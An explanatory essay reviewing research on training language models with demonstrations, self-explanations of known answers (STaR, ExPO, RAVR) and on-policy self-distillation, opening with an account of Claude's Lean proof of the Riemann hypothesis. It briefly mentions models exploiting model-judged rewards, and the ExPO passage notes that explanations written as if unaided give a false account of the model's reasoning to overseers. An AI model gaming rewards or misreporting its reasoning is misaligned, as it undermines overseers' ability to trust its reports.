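On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Anthropic's model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long, and there was no ordinary paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions came to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a mathematician nearly seven years to read at 100 pages a day.

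The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted every step. Two tools confirmed that the code proved exactly the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted that version. Their vetting matters because a proof checker can't tell whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. If someone had written the hypothesis down wrongly, a flawless proof could have established something else. Computers checked an argument that nobody could have read in a day, but people still had to judge whether the statement was right, and it was short enough for them to understand.

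People are now trying to learn from the proof, but mathematicians can know that the result is true long before they understand why. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes successfully checking the original proof and a 76,000-line version that appeared five days later. He is also writing a guide for human readers, with help from AI models. The second draft is 265 pages long and still relies on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright.

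No human had this proof to show Claude, but Claude did have human help. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge says that he guided the work towards a case resembling a simpler one they already understood, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Torres reports a mathematician's view that the argument also draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The proof is an example of finished work passing a verifier, not of a model learning from one, as R1-Zero did.

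### Unnecessary, limiting or harmful

People often cite these cases as evidence for three different claims: that models don't need demonstrations, that demonstrations limit what models can achieve, and that demonstrations make models worse.

AlphaGo Zero shows that human demonstrations are unnecessary for Go, since it started with random weights and the rules. R1-Zero's base model had already read a vast amount of human writing, including a lot of mathematical reasoning, and some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek showed only that a model with this background could do without a further stage of imitating worked solutions, and this depended on a reliable verifier. For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek used human-annotated data and kept reinforcement learning short, because a model can learn to exploit a reward that comes from another model's judgment. The Riemann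 proof shows that a model can prove a result without seeing it demonstrated, but it doesn't show that Claude could have done so without everything people had already proved.

Reasonable evidence suggests that imitation alone limits a model. The network that copied human Go players soon fell behind the one that learned by playing itself, and it had no way to learn that a move people favour is a mistake. But reinforcement learning can later remove this limit. The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol started from human games, as did AlphaGo Master, a later version that beat top professionals 60–0 online. The claim in *DeepSeek-R1* that human examples inherently cap performance is therefore too strong if it covers models that later learn from their own attempts.

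Expertise reversal would require human examples to make the models worse, and the evidence for this claim is the weakest. The apprentices who had outgrown worked examples did worse with them than without them. The closest comparison in Go is AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points higher and won 89 of their 100 games. However, Master also used board features designed by hand and an older way of evaluating positions, so the human games may not explain the gap. R1 likewise finished more than nine points below R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad, but it had also been trained on general tasks and rewarded for keeping to one language. A better test would hold the problems and the training method fixed and change only the solutions, as Zhou and colleagues do when they compare expert solutions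 with answer-conditioned explanations.

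## ExPO: a model that explains an answer it has been given

Siegler's five-year-olds learned the most when they explained an answer an adult had told them was right. AI researchers have had language models do something similar since at least 2022.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on reasoning it had written itself. They showed it a few worked examples, had it reason through thousands of questions, and kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer. They trained the original model on this reasoning, used the improved model to write more, and repeated the process.

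On its own, this loop stops helping once the model can't solve any new questions. So when the model got a question wrong, the researchers marked the right answer in the prompt and asked the model to give its reasoning again. In one example, the question was where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" was marked as correct. They removed the mark before training, so the model learned as if it had reached the answer without help.

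On a test of common sense, GPT-J scored 60.0 per cent after training on answers alone, 68.8 per cent after training on its own reasoning that had led to correct answers, and 72.5 per cent when the training also included its explanations of answers it had been shown. On school mathematics, adding these explanations raised the score only from 10.1 to 10.7 per cent. The model could rarely explain the mathematics answers it was shown, so the explanations covered only 0.5 per cent of the training problems, compared with 8.5 per cent for common sense.

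Some of the explanations were empty assertions that the answer must have some property mentioned in the question, and that the marked answer had this property and was therefore correct. Zelikman and colleagues kept any reasoning that ended in the right answer, which is a weak filter when the model has already seen that answer.

### When every attempt fails

Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty with hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average, eight attempts will all fail about 92 per cent of the time. When all eight rewards are zero, the model learns nothing from GRPO, the method DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. Training often also includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Without a signal from the rewards, only this penalty changes the model, and it can undo earlier progress.

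ExPO, the method of Zhou and colleagues, supplies a good solution when the model can't find one. They propose two conditions for a useful solution:

1. The model should be fairly likely to write it already.
2. After reading it, the model should give the right answer a higher probability than it would after reading its own failed attempt.

The second condition follows from how a model reaches an answer. Its chance of answering correctly is

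P(right) = Σ π(c | q) π(a* | q, c)

where q is the question, a* is the right answer, c is a chain of thought, and π is the probability the model gives to each. The sum covers every chain of thought the model might write. Moving probability from a chain that rarely leads to a* to one that often does will raise the total.

To get such a solution, the researchers put the right answer in the prompt and sample an explanation, c̃, from the same model:

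c̃ ~ π(c | q, a*)

The ExPO paper then proves that, on average, reasoning sampled when the model is shown the right answer makes that answer at least as probable as reasoning sampled without it. For example, suppose a weak model has two ways of calculating 17 × 24.

| Method | How often the model uses it | Chance it gives 408 | How often, given that the answer is 408 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess from memory | 90% | 10% | 50% |
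| Split the 24 | 10% | 90% | 50% |

Normally the model gets 408 in 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of attempts. Half of those successes come from guessing and half from splitting. If the model's explanations follow the same proportions, they use splitting half the time instead of a tenth of the time, and reasoning in those proportions leads to 408 in 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 50 per cent of cases.

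*RAVR* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result and shows that the gain from seeing the answer equals the variance in the success rates of the model's different lines of reasoning, divided by their average success rate. In the example, this is 0.0576 / 0.18 = 0.32, the difference between 18 and 50 per cent. If all the lines of reasoning available to the model are equally bad, the variance is zero and seeing the answer doesn't help. *Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* (2026) extends the lemma to a broader score for useful reasoning, but has to assume that more useful reasoning is no less likely to be correct.

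The lemma describes an ideal model that, given the prompt, reweights its lines of reasoning exactly as Bayes' rule requires. A real model continues the text of the prompt and is not guaranteed to produce explanations with those probabilities. A sentence can also meet the second condition without explaining anything. For example, "The answer is 408" makes 408 almost certain to follow.

### A right answer with wrong steps

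One problem in the ExPO paper concerns a box of six cards. Three are black on both sides, two are red on both sides, and one is black on one side and red on the other. You draw a card at random, look at one side, and see red. What is the probability that the other side is red too?

The box has five red sides, and four of them belong to cards that are red on both sides, so the answer is 4/5. Without help, the model correctly counted five red sides but assigned all five to the double-red cards and answered 1. When given 4/5, it found the step it had missed, that only four of the five red sides have red on the back.

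But the explanation also contains mistakes. It gives the number of card sides as six, when six cards have 12, and so puts the chance of seeing red at 5/6 instead of 5/12. These errors don't affect the final answer, which doesn't depend on either number. The explanation ends with a muddled summary in which four cards have two red sides each. Training a model on this text would reinforce the right idea along with some false arithmetic.

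Siegler's question to the children had the same weakness. Knowing the right answer helps a learner find a good reason for it, but the learner may still give a bad one. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare the explanations with attempts made without the answer, based on the number of correct steps in each. The explanations did much better, but this measure can favour longer answers and doesn't penalise false steps.

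In a stricter test, Lin and colleagues took 50 hard questions that a small thinking model had got wrong in all eight attempts, gave it the answers, and asked for the reasoning. GPT-5 judged more than half of the explanations to be sound. A model of this kind trained with their method scored 40.9 per cent on the science test GPQA-Diamond, compared with 35.4 per cent for one trained with a strong form of ordinary reinforcement learning.

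ExPO prompts the model to write as if it were discovering the answer, and never to hint that it has seen it. This is practical because the model won't have the answer when people use it. But the resulting text gives a false account of the model's own reasoning, even when the science in it is correct. An overseer who reads a chain of thought to learn how a model reached its answer has some reason to worry about training on such text.

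### Results on the hardest problems

Zhou and colleagues used the explanations in two kinds of training, one of which was ordinary reinforcement learning with an extra term that makes the model more likely to produce the explanation. This term had a weight of 0.04. Raising the weight to 0.5 made the results worse, probably because the model relied too heavily on imperfect explanations. For comparison, they trained other models with expert solutions in place of the explanations, or with reinforcement learning alone.

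The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. The measure is pass@4, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts is right.

| Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the model's own explanations (ExPO) | 96% | 91% | 86% | 76% | 23% |
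| With expert solutions | 95% | 89% | 83% | 65% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 91% | 84% | 77% | 39% | 2% |

The training method made little difference on easy problems, but on the hardest ones, the model trained with ExPO solved almost twice as many as the model trained with expert solutions and more than ten times as many as the model trained with reinforcement learning alone. Before training, the model solved only 9 per cent of the level 5 problems even with 128 attempts at each, so ExPO seems to have done more than help it succeed more often on problems it could already sometimes solve.

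Reinforcement learning alone resembles the group of Siegler's children who heard only whether they were right. Like the children, the model improved more when it explained a known answer. Expert solutions also helped, though less than the model's own explanations. They raised the level 5 score from 2 to 12 per cent, so this result isn't expertise reversal.

The other kind of training was preference training, in which a model learns to favour one response over another. The preferred response was either the model's explanation or an expert solution, and the rejected one was the model's unaided attempt. The researchers compared explanations with expert solutions in eight settings, covering two models, two sets of problems, and responses that were either fixed in advance or refreshed during training. In seven settings, training on explanations produced scores 7 to 11 points higher. In the eighth,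 LLaMA-3.2-3B with refreshed responses on MATH, training on expert solutions produced the higher score, 53.6 per cent against 50.2, although the paper describes the advantage of explanations as consistent.

Larger models gained less from either kind of help. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, expert solutions added 11.6 points to the overall MATH score and explanations added 18.4. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the gains were 1.7 and 5.1. This fits the prediction that the benefit of help should shrink as skill grows, but the researchers trained the larger models differently, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. The results are also limited evidence about today's strongest systems, since the largest model had 8 billion parameters and none was a thinking model. Later experiments showed that seeing known solutions in training can harm thinking models.

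ExPO needs an answer key but not expert solutions. If an answer in the key is wrong, the model has to justify something false, which is a serious problem when the people writing the key know less than the model.

### Is it enough for a solution to sound like the model?

Students seem to learn something from producing an explanation beyond what it contains. A model trained with ExPO can't, because its parameters don't change while it writes. It learns only when developers later train it on the text, and the same text would have the same effect whoever had written it. So if a model learns more from its own explanations than from an expert's solutions, the cause must be something about the text.

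Zhou and colleagues think the main cause is their first condition, closeness to what the model would already write. Unlikely tokens produce larger corrections in training, so an expert solution may well change the model more. But they argue that this change helps less, because a model gains little from a solution it will hardly ever produce. Their mathematical argument for this is weak. It requires a solution's effect on the others to become negligible when that solution is unlikely, but the lemma offered in support shows that the quantity measuring this effect rises as the solution becomes less likely.

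The paper's example suggests another possible cause. For 9!/8!, where 9! means 9 × 8 × … × 1, the expert solution is just the two products written out, followed by the answer, 9. In its explanation, the model first defines the symbol, then states that 9! = 9 × 8!, and then cancels. This explanation is closer to the model's usual style, but it also fills a gap the expert left, much as good physics students filled gaps in their textbook.

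Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, tried to separate style from content. They used Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that had solved 12 per cent of a set of MATH problems. They trained it on several versions of the solutions, including human solutions paraphrased by the larger Gemma-2-27B and solutions that Gemma-2-27B wrote itself.

| Solutions used in training | Score on MATH |
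|---|---|
| Written by people | 17% |
| Written by people, paraphrased by the larger model | 20% |
| Written by the larger model, right final answer | 23% |
| Written by the larger model, wrong final answer | 19% |
| Written by the larger model, half of them deliberately full of errors | 14% |
| Written by the larger model, all of them deliberately full of errors | 8% |

For a 9-billion-parameter version of the model, paraphrasing raised the score from 30 to 37 per cent. The researchers had told the larger model to add no new details, so the difference is some evidence that wording itself matters. However, the small model's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts a text, was only slightly lower for the paraphrases (3.87) than for the originals (4.00). Such a small change may not explain the improvement, and the paraphrases may simply have been clearer.

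The quality of the reasoning helps explain why training on solutions with wrong answers worked better than training on correct human solutions. When the researchers inspected ten of these wrong-answer solutions, six had only minor faults. Of ten solutions with right answers, four were fundamentally flawed, so a right answer was a poor guide to sound reasoning. Training only on thoroughly bad reasoning still left the model worse than when it started. Errors mattered more in a game that requires an exact sequence of arithmetic steps to reach a target, where the model scored 36 per cent after training on right answers and 16 per cent after training on wrong ones.

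Earlier, *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) had found that text from other models is less surprising to a model than human text, and that models learn more from it. But the least surprising text isn't the best to learn from. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), Yang, Lai and colleagues had 11 thinking models solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five other models on each set of solutions. Qwen-2.5-7B reached 52.0 per cent after training on moderately surprising solutions (0.65 on their scale), 47.6 per cent with another model's less surprising solutions (0.55), and 42.7 per cent with very surprising ones (1.36).

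The most useful solutions contained tokens that the learner gave a low probability but still ranked among its top few choices. The researchers combined these two properties into a single score that predicted how well the trained models would do, with an average rank correlation of 0.86. They compare the result to the zone of proximal development, a term from psychology for tasks a learner can do with help but not yet alone. The result also explains why a model's own explanation of a known answer might work so well. The wording is familiar to the model, but the answer leads it to reasoning it would seldom have produced.

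If expert solutions are too unlike the model's own writing for it to learn well by imitation, developers may be able to use them in another way. The method in *POPE* (2026) puts the beginning of an expert solution in the prompt as a hint, lets the model finish it, and rewards the attempts that succeed. The model never has to imitate the expert's text. Half the training problems come without hints, so that the skill carries over to unaided work. *Reinforcement Learning With Hints* reports that this raised the single-attempt score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 31.0 to 37.8 per cent, and on another from 49.6 to 53.1 per cent. Teachers do something similar when they remove the last steps of a worked example and let the student complete it. The method needs at least part of a correct solution, though, whereas ExPO needs only the answer.

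### Explaining why an expert's action was better

Explaining both why the right answer is right and why the alternatives are wrong may be more useful than explaining the right answer alone, as Siegler found with the equals sign. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with agents, which are models that take a series of actions in an environment such as a shopping website.

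The researchers started with demonstrations by experts. At each step, the model proposed some other actions and tried them to see what each led to. It then wrote an explanation of why the expert's action was better. For example, if a shopper has a $20 budget, the expert clicks on a $15 blue shirt and the model might propose a $30 red one. The model would then explain that the red shirt is over budget, and the same reasoning applies to other purchases. The researchers then trained the model on both the explanation and the expert's action.

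Explaining outperformed plain imitation in all 24 comparisons, which covered eight kinds of task and three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The gains varied widely: with the largest model, success at planning trips rose from 17.2 to 32.2 per cent, while the score for answering questions by web search rose only from 41.0 to 41.8.

On two of the tasks, they also tested STaR-style explanations, in which the model justified the expert's action without trying alternatives.

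| Training (Llama-3.1-8B) | Online shopping | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the expert | 47.3% | 80.5% |
| Imitating, with explanations of the expert's action only | 25.0% | 74.2% |
| Imitating, with explanations that compare observed results | 58.2% | 85.2% |
| Predicting the results of actions, then imitating | 58.6% | 85.9% |

Explaining a correct action did harm when the model had no evidence about why the action was correct, so explaining a right answer is not always enough. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the explanations contained invented facts. An arithmetic problem contains what you need to explain its answer, but a web page may not show why an expert clicked one button instead of another.

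The models in the last row also saw what happened after different actions, but they only learned to predict the results and wrote no explanations. They did as well as the models that explained, so on these tasks the benefit may have come from seeing the consequences rather than from explaining them. Across all 24 comparisons, the models that explained did better in 13, the models that predicted did better in nine, and two were ties. Explaining's clearest advantage was in trip planning, where an action has to satisfy several constraints at once.

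It worked best with two to four alternatives. With more, some of the model's own actions would also have succeeded, and the model had to explain why those actions were worse.

### Learning only from looking back

Light, Cui and colleagues removed the expert altogether in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (September 2026). In their method, a model tries to fix a software bug and then writes a retrospective on the attempt. The prompt asks for an important assumption or decision, the evidence for or against it, any correction, and signs of when the lesson would apply again. The researchers train the model to reproduce only the retrospective, not the actions it took, and they don't give it the retrospective when it works on later tasks.

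These texts are partly self-explanations and partly self-reports, since they discuss both the software and what the model did. Based on the human studies, we would expect little benefit from them. The children Siegler studied gained nothing from explaining their own reasoning, and prompts that ask students about their own performance have the smallest average effect.

The method nevertheless improved the model, Qwen3.5-4B. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, its success rate rose from 44.2 to 49.2 per cent after 20 rounds of training. GRPO reached 48.0 per cent after 40 rounds. That difference is only six problems and could be due to chance, but the retrospective method was faster, taking 4.3 hours for 40 rounds compared with 8.3 for GRPO. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the model started at 23.9 per cent and reached 25.3 with GRPO. The retrospective method's score is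 26.8 per cent in the paper's abstract and 29.0 per cent in its main text.

The researchers also trained the model on single problems that it had failed all 64 times it tried, where GRPO would have had no successes to learn from. After 40 rounds it solved one of them in 1.75 per cent of attempts and another in 3.29 per cent. These rates are low, but they show that a model can start learning from failures alone.

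Light and colleagues suggest that training on a description changes what a model does because, to predict the retrospective, the model has to make better use of the record of its actions, and this changes parameters it also uses when acting. They had another model, GPT-6 Astra, label individual steps from earlier attempts as correct or incorrect. Training on retrospectives made 32 per cent of the correct steps more likely, compared with 21 per cent of the incorrect ones. GRPO made 44 per cent of the correct steps and 45 per cent of the incorrect ones more likely, so it hardly distinguished between them.

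The model did just as well, at 49.2 per cent, when nobody told it whether its attempt had succeeded. This seems to contradict the prediction that learners gain more from explaining an answer they know is right than from explaining their own unchecked work. But the model's work wasn't really unchecked, because it could run tests on the software and see error messages, whereas a five-year-old looking at two rows of tokens gets no such feedback. The researchers also didn't have the model explain an expert's solution to the same problems, a comparison that would test the prediction.

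## Self-distillation: when a known solution harms models that already reason well

ExPO has a model write an explanation of a known answer and then trains the model on that text. On-policy self-distillation skips the explanation. Instead, a copy of the model that can see the solution grades the model's own attempt token by token. According to Robert and Qader, the method matched reinforcement learning in mathematics in early results while generating far fewer tokens. But when other researchers tried it on thinking models, the models often got worse.

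The copy with the solution is the teacher, and it usually stays fixed while training moves the other copy, the student, towards its probabilities. The loss measures the average gap between the two:

loss = (1/N) Σₙ Σᵥ T(v) log(T(v) / S(v))

Here N is the number of tokens in the attempt, and T(v) and S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to token v at position n. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two copies assign the same probability to every token. Some studies measure the gap slightly differently. Training reduces this loss by changing each token's score in proportion to T(v) − S(v).

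Suppose the student writes "17 × 4 = 68" and then "Wait", and only two tokens are plausible at each of the last two positions. The probabilities are invented.

| Position | Token | Student | Teacher | Change in score (proportional to) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After "17 × 4 =" | 68 | 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| | 58 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| After "68" | So | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| | Wait | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

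The gap is 0.23 at the first position and 0.37 at the second, so the loss is their average, 0.30. The first correction improves the student's arithmetic, but the second makes the student less likely to stop and check. The teacher doesn't need to check because it can see the solution, but the student won't have one on the next problem, where it may well write 58.

### Correct reasoning that made a model worse

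In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined how a model's reasoning changes when it can see a solution. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a thinking model with 7 billion parameters, on 100 problems that it solved in an eighth to a half of its attempts. They counted its uses of ten words that often express doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

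| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its thinking part | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including the thinking | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Longer responses contain more words of every kind, but the rate of words expressing doubt also fell, from about 14 per thousand tokens to about five.

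The researchers then trained the model to imitate 800 correct responses, written either without help or with the full solution in view. After training on responses written without help, its score on AIME 2024 changed little, from 54.8 to 51.0 per cent. After training on responses written with the solution in view, its score fell to 20.2 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 92.2 to 65.5 per cent on MATH500, a much easier test.

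That experiment used plain imitation of finished text. On-policy self-distillation with the full solution also did harm, reducing the AIME 2024 score by about 40 per cent. GRPO raised the score slightly. The harm from self-distillation was smaller when the teacher saw the solution without its thinking part.

The model may also have done worse because it learned to stop too early. The responses written with help averaged about 2,000 tokens, and the others about 12,000. To test whether doubt matters, Kim and colleagues trained the model with GRPO but penalized the ten words wherever they appeared, even in correct attempts. Scores fell, though less than under self-distillation. This is good evidence that suppressing these words can do harm. However, the responses also became shorter, so the experiment doesn't show how much the loss of doubt and the shorter length each contributed.

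In chemistry, self-distillation shortened responses and improved scores. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the task being narrow, since the chemistry questions were of only six types and the test used the same types. A model that has practised a few kinds of problem many times has less need to check its work. In mathematics, self-distilled models also learned quickly from 128 or fewer problems, but with 512 they fell behind models trained with GRPO. The quick learning didn't carry over to unfamiliar competition problems, where the models trained on the fewest problems did worst.

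### Five thinking models with an informed teacher

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five thinking models on 15,000 mathematics problems, giving the teacher full solutions. They tested the models on three competitions of 30 problems each, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Thinking model | Before | After | Change in points, with 95% interval |
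|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% | −6.4 (−9.5 to −3.7) |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% | −5.7 (−8.8 to −2.7) |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | −5.8 (−9.0 to −2.8) |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% | −3.7 (−6.5 to −1.0) |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% | −0.8 (−2.8 to +1.1) |

All five scores fell, although the change for OLMo could easily be chance.

The solution seems to have caused much of the damage. When the larger Qwen3-8B taught Qwen3-1.7B without seeing solutions, the smaller model's average rose from 37.2 to 39.2 per cent. When the larger model could see them, the average fell to 35.0. The two-point gain is close to the limit of what chance would produce, but the 4.2-point gap between the two conditions is clearer. Showing the teacher only the final answer also lowered the models' scores less than showing it the full solution.

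The harm depended on how long the models could reason. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per attempt, the trained models did about as well as before or better. With a limit of 32,000 or more, they did worse. Shorter reasoning helps a model that would otherwise run out of tokens, but a model with tokens to spare loses the chance to find and fix mistakes.

Kaur and colleagues also had an informed and an uninformed teacher score the same attempts. In one attempt that was heading for a wrong answer, the student wrote "But wait". The informed teacher gave "wait" less than a hundredth of the probability the student had given it. So the informed teacher's scores discouraged the student from reconsidering an attempt that was going wrong.

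A teacher model can apparently use a worked solution to reach the answer without detecting where a student's attempt went wrong. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested these two abilities separately in three Qwen3 models. Given an attempt that had already gone wrong, the 8-billion-parameter model reached a valid solution 63.0 per cent of the time without help and 88.5 per cent with the worked solution. But when asked whether a partial attempt was correct so far, the models given the solution caught only 13 to 25.5 per cent of the faulty ones. The two larger models caught fewer with the solution than without it.

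After training, the five thinking models wrote responses about a fifth shorter. They also used slightly fewer words of doubt per thousand tokens. Words such as "maybe" fell from 3.79 to 3.62 and words such as "check" from 1.63 to 1.35. Kaur and colleagues don't claim that this caused the lower scores.

They also compared thinking models with non-thinking ones, this time training on Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target.

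| Model | Countdown | Three mathematics competitions | All four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct (non-thinking) | 84.1% → 86.5% | 45.7% → 45.7% | 55.3% → 55.9% |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct (non-thinking) | 77.5% → 81.4% | 39.2% → 38.7% | 48.8% → 49.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 94.5% → 94.7% | 72.0% → 70.4% | 77.6% → 76.5% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 87.9% → 89.0% | 61.2% → 63.1% | 67.9% → 69.5% |

Kaur and colleagues conclude that self-distillation helps non-thinking models more reliably, but this table only weakly supports that conclusion. The non-thinking models improved at the game they had practised but not at the competitions, and their overall gains of 0.6 points could easily be due to chance. The only overall gain too large to attribute to chance was in a thinking model, OLMo-7B-Think.

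A better comparison uses a single model, Qwen3-4B, which can run with its thinking mode on or off. Its average score fell from 59.1 to 53.2 per cent when it wrote its training attempts with thinking on, but only to 59.0 when it wrote them with thinking off. The researchers tested it with thinking on in both cases, so the damage seems to come from the long thinking attempts.

### Moving away from the informed teacher

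If training a model to imitate an informed teacher makes it reason less, training it away from the teacher might make it reason more. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, using three Qwen3 models with thinking turned off throughout. They first trained the models towards the teacher, as usual. The smallest model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 14.8 to about 9.4 per cent, and its responses shrank from 3,900 tokens to 2,500.

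They then reversed the direction by training the student towards probabilities proportional to S(v)²/T(v), which favour tokens that the student gives a higher probability than the teacher does. In the example, the student gives "Wait" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, so the new target is 0.9. The same formula would cut the probability of the correct 68 from 0.6 to 0.2. Reversal therefore undoes the teacher's good corrections as well as its bad ones. It may have worked because the largest differences between the two models' probabilities in practice were on words such as "maybe", "however" and "wait".

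The last column below comes from Kaur and colleagues, who tested the same three models with thinking on and no extra training.

| AIME 2024 | Thinking off, before training | Moved away from the teacher | Same, but the teacher saw another problem's solution | Thinking on, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.4% | 41.0% | 40.0% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.1% | 67.1% | 60.4% | 72.7% |
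| Qwen3-8B | 27.1% | 73.8% | 71.5% | 75.8% |

These gains are very large, but no model did better than it already could with thinking on. The training probably restored the long reasoning that turning off thinking mode had suppressed. This would also explain why a solution to the wrong problem worked nearly as well. The relevant and irrelevant solutions moved the teacher's probabilities in the same direction for over 91 per cent of the tokens that both noticeably affected.

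There are reasons for caution. The scores are the best each model reached during training, on a test of only 30 problems. With the reversal at full strength, all three models scored zero by the sixtieth step because every response hit the length limit. All three are also Qwen models, and Robert and Qader warn that even a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models, though it doesn't for Llama or OLMo.

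Length alone doesn't explain the improvement. In another experiment, He and colleagues showed the teacher only a final answer, chosen to match the student's. Training the smallest model to move away from this teacher lengthened its responses from 3,900 tokens to more than 32,000, but raised its score only to 16.3 per cent. Seeing the answer had mainly made the teacher more likely to end the response, so the student learned to keep writing rather than to check its work.

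He and colleagues also found a flaw in a common version of self-distillation. To stop a few tokens from dominating the loss, many researchers cap each token's term in the sum. A term that reaches the cap no longer affects training, and the terms that reach it belong to tokens the teacher favours more than the student does. If C is the teacher's total probability on the capped tokens, the student is really moving towards

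- C × S(v) for a capped token, and
- T(v) + C × S(v) for any other token.

In the example, "So" reaches the cap, which makes C 0.9. The target for "Wait" becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, slightly above the student's original 0.5. This moves the student away from the teacher, although the method was meant to bring them closer. With this loss, the largest model improved from 26.3 to 49.6 per cent while its probabilities moved further from the teacher's. He and colleagues used an extremely low cap of 0.0000001, though, and many other studies use 0.05, which fewer terms should reach.

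### Gains that don't come from the solution

In many of the studies that report gains, the teacher has its thinking mode on and the student has it off, so the teacher has two advantages, the solution and a better way of reasoning. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) separated these advantages in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* by withholding the solution. Across three Qwen3 models tested with thinking on, this kind of training raised the average score from 53.5 to 56.2 per cent when the teacher saw solutions and to 55.4 per cent when it didn't. Qiu and Agarwal tested their trained models with thinking off. Students whose teacher hadn't seen solutions scored higher than those whose teacher had, by 15.2 points at 4 billion parameters and 8.6 points at 8 billion.

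When the teacher and student used the same mode, Li and colleagues found small losses. The average fell from 53.5 to 50.7 per cent with thinking on for both, and from 15.8 to 15.2 with thinking off for both. Responses grew 18 per cent longer with thinking on and more than doubled in length with thinking off, so shorter reasoning can't fully explain the harm from self-distillation. These runs used the capped loss, which might account for the extra length.

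*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with Qwen3-1.7B. A thinking teacher given no extra information improved the student by 1.8 points, one shown a polished solution by 3.1, and even one shown the wrong answer by 1.7. The solution seems to have added about a point, which was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing six kinds of help. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, showing the teacher a complete reasoning trace added two points halfway through training.

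They then changed only how the student wrote its training attempts. With the same solutions, performance rose when the attempts were short and direct and fell when they involved long thinking, in both models. This agrees with Kaur and colleagues' result for Qwen3-4B and adds a second family of models.

### Answers, hints, plans and critiques

The teacher doesn't have to see a full solution. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, replaced it with hints that never stated the answer. Some hints named a method or theorem, others suggested a way to look at the problem, and the vaguest gave only the problem's category. The vaguest hints were about 18 tokens long, compared with 657 for a full solution. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is More Privileged Information Better?*, used a structured plan that listed the starting point, goal, constraints and sequence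 of moves.

| What the teacher saw | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tian and colleagues** | | | |
| No training | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Name of a method | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Way to look at the problem | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category of problem | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Final answer only | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |
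| **Zhao and colleagues** | | | |
| No training | 36.7% | 61.8% | 62.3% |
| Full solution | 41.1% | 61.7% | 63.6% |
| Plan | 43.1% | 64.3% | 65.4% |

The scores are averages over three mathematics competitions. They overstate how well the trained models perform, because both teams picked the best checkpoint for each test. Comparisons between trained models given different kinds of help are fairer, because the teams picked checkpoints this way for all of them.

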